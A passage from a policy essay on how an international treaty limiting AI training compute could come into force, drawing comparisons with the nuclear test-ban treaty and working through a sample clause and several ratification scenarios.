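At this rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1 about fifteen months after that model's release, so the proposed ban may already allow what it would have prevented in early 2025. If the treaty took as long to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, a run within the legal limit could match one that used more than 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

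The calculation assumes that a historical trend continues, but the pace could well change. The agreement's technical body could also lower the limits, but it will not exist until the agreement takes effect. Similarly, the states that ratified the test ban cannot amend Annex 2 until that treaty enters into force.

A list of names can go out of date as well. The Soviet Union signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991 and ceased to exist that December. The treaty took effect three years later, after a protocol had put four successor states in the Soviet Union's place. The United States and China are unlikely to disappear, but a third country could become a leading developer, particularly if better methods reduce the number of chips it needs. Scher and colleagues thought that if only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple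 of years.

Naming a state would also do little to win over its legislature. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used a database of 128 agreements to look for features that explain why states sign arms control agreements and then fail to ratify them. They found no statistically significant effect from the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether an agreement was bilateral. They suspect domestic politics matters more, and give the two-thirds vote required in the US Senate as an example.

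The study came out of a two-day research event and did not test entry-into-force clauses. It measured the share of signatories that have not ratified, which doesn't explain why the test-ban treaty is not in force. Whether a treaty enters into force depends much less on how many states have not ratified than on whether its clause requires those states to do so. Only nine of the test-ban treaty's 188 signatories, about 5%, have not ratified. The study gives higher shares for three treaties that are in force: 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 28% for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

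### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A test ban and a limit on AI both ask rivals to give up something that could make them stronger, and both depend on a few states. But some of the differences between them strengthen the case for naming those states in the treaty, while others weaken it.

Some differences between AI and nuclear testing strengthen the case for requiring the leading states to ratify. By 1996 the main nuclear powers had data from about two thousand tests, so they could stop testing without losing their weapons. An AI company that stopped training larger models would give up future products and revenue, and might soon fall behind. Britain could have accepted a test ban that left India out, but an American government would find it much harder to accept a limit on AI that left China out.

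Verifying an AI treaty would also depend more on consent than verifying the test ban does. A seismic station can detect an underground explosion from another continent, which is why the Preparatory Commission in Vienna could start work even though the test ban has not taken effect. A training run produces no such signal. Satellites and electricity use may reveal a large data centre, but inspectors would need access to the building or the chips to find out what the computers were doing. A country that stayed outside an AI treaty would therefore be much harder to monitor than North Korea has been for nuclear tests.

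Other differences make a rigid list more dangerous for AI than for nuclear testing. Nuclear testing had almost stopped by the time the test ban opened for signature, so the delay has done less harm than supporters feared. AI companies are unlikely to pause for years while a legislature decides whether to ratify. They can also move to a country with looser rules, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, while an army cannot. And AI development has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it would face no binding international limits before an AI treaty entered into force.

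An AI treaty could also give states outside it a much stronger complaint than India had. Article XIV placed no duty on India. Under MIRI's draft, countries that stay out would lose access to AI chips. If they tried to build superintelligence, parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Governments facing those consequences would have good reason to oppose the treaty's adoption, whether or not the entry-into-force clause named them.

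### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration written to test these arguments. It does not come from any government or published proposal, and its numbers are placeholders.

> 1. **Condition.** This treaty enters into force 30 days after the core states listed in the annex and any ten other states have ratified it. The core states are the United States and China.
> 2. **Consent to listing.** The annex may list a state only if that state agreed in writing before the treaty's adoption or, if added later, before its addition.
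> 3. **Deadline.** If the treaty is not in force twelve months after it opens for signature, the depositary shall convene the states that have ratified it within 30 days, and every six months after that.
> 4. **Waiver.** Those states may, by a two-thirds majority, waive any unmet part of paragraph 1 and bring the treaty into force among the states that accept the decision. A state that does not accept is not bound until paragraph 1 is met.
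> 5. **Revising the list.** The same majority may add or remove a core state, before or after entry into force. A state that ratified under an earlier list may keep the earlier condition for itself.
> 6. **Interim duties.** Once both original core states have signed, every signatory shall declare its large clusters of AI chips, give notice of large training runs and permit no run above a common ceiling. These duties end at entry into force, after 24 months, or 30 days after a core state announces that it will not ratify, whichever comes first.
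> 7. **Departure.** If a core state withdraws, any other party may suspend its own obligations from the day the withdrawal takes effect.

Paragraph 2 would force negotiators to find out before the vote whether the indispensable states accept that status, which Ramaker did not do with India. The right to decline in paragraph 4 comes from Ramaker's June 1996 compromise, WP.334. Paragraph 7 adds protection for states if a rival leaves the treaty, which the test-ban treaty lacks.

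The interim duties are the hardest part to get right. If each country could repeat training runs as large as its own biggest, the leader would keep its advantage, which was India's complaint about nuclear testing. A common ceiling would be fairer, but the leader may refuse it because it lets the follower catch up. American senators would also object to limits that applied before they had voted. A president could rely on existing powers for some of the duties, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that President Biden's successor rescinded his 2023 executive order on AI.

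The table compares the clause with three simpler ones.

| Clause | Both leaders ratify | One leader refuses | A supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any twelve states | In force, perhaps before either leader has joined | In force without it, and the other leader may stay out too | In force |
| United States and China, no waiver | In force | Never in force | In force |
| United States, China, Netherlands and South Korea, no waiver | In force only if the other two also ratify | Never in force | Never in force |
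| Sample clause | In force | A conference after twelve months; the other leader decides whether to be bound | In force |

#### Both leaders ratify

Suppose the treaty opens on 1 March and both core states, China and the United States, sign that day, so the interim duties begin. China ratifies in July, the tenth other state in September and the United States in December. The treaty takes effect in January, ten months after it opened. China runs no risk by ratifying first, because only the interim duties apply to it until the United States ratifies. If neither wants to go first, they can deposit their ratifications on the same day, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970.

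The ten other ratifications could be slow to arrive, since the Council of Europe's convention received only one in its first 21 months. If only seven other states had ratified after a year, the conference would have nine members, and six votes would be enough to go ahead.

#### One leader refuses

Suppose that after a year the United States and fourteen other states have ratified, but China has not. These fifteen states make up the conference, which needs ten votes to waive the requirement that China ratify. The United States cannot stop the other fourteen from waiving it, but it can decline to be bound.

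If it declines, the treaty could take effect among fourteen states that do little frontier development. Under rules like MIRI's, they would then have to restrict sales of chips and chip-making machines to both leaders. South Korea and the Netherlands are very unlikely to agree to restrict sales to the United States, so the fourteen would probably wait instead. The interim duties would expire after two years, and governments would have to negotiate again.

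If the United States accepts, it limits its own companies while the coalition cuts off China's supplies. China would then lose something by staying out, as India did under the Montreal Protocol, and might reconsider. But MIRI estimated in 2025 that the American lead was only about six months, so a president might accept only if the treaty allowed a quick exit. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice to withdraw, which would make the waiver very hard for the United States to use.

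The sample clause would put less pressure on the United States to join than on China. If China ratified and the United States refused, the United States would still have most of the world's AI computing power and the companies that design the chips. Its allies that make the other components would be unlikely to stop supplying it. No entry-into-force clause can correct that imbalance.

#### A supplier refuses

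Suppose both leaders and ten other states ratify, but a country that makes one component of AI chips does not. The treaty still takes effect, because the annex does not list that country. The parties can then use trade to persuade it to join. Under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, for instance, they would normally refuse to sell AI chips to a country outside the treaty.

This works well if other companies can make the same component. No other company can replace ASML, so if the missing country is the Netherlands, the parties would need a separate agreement on where ASML's machines may go. They would still negotiate from a better position than under a longer list, because the limits would already bind the two leading developers, and the Dutch government could ask for something in return for its cooperation but could not hold up the whole treaty to get it.
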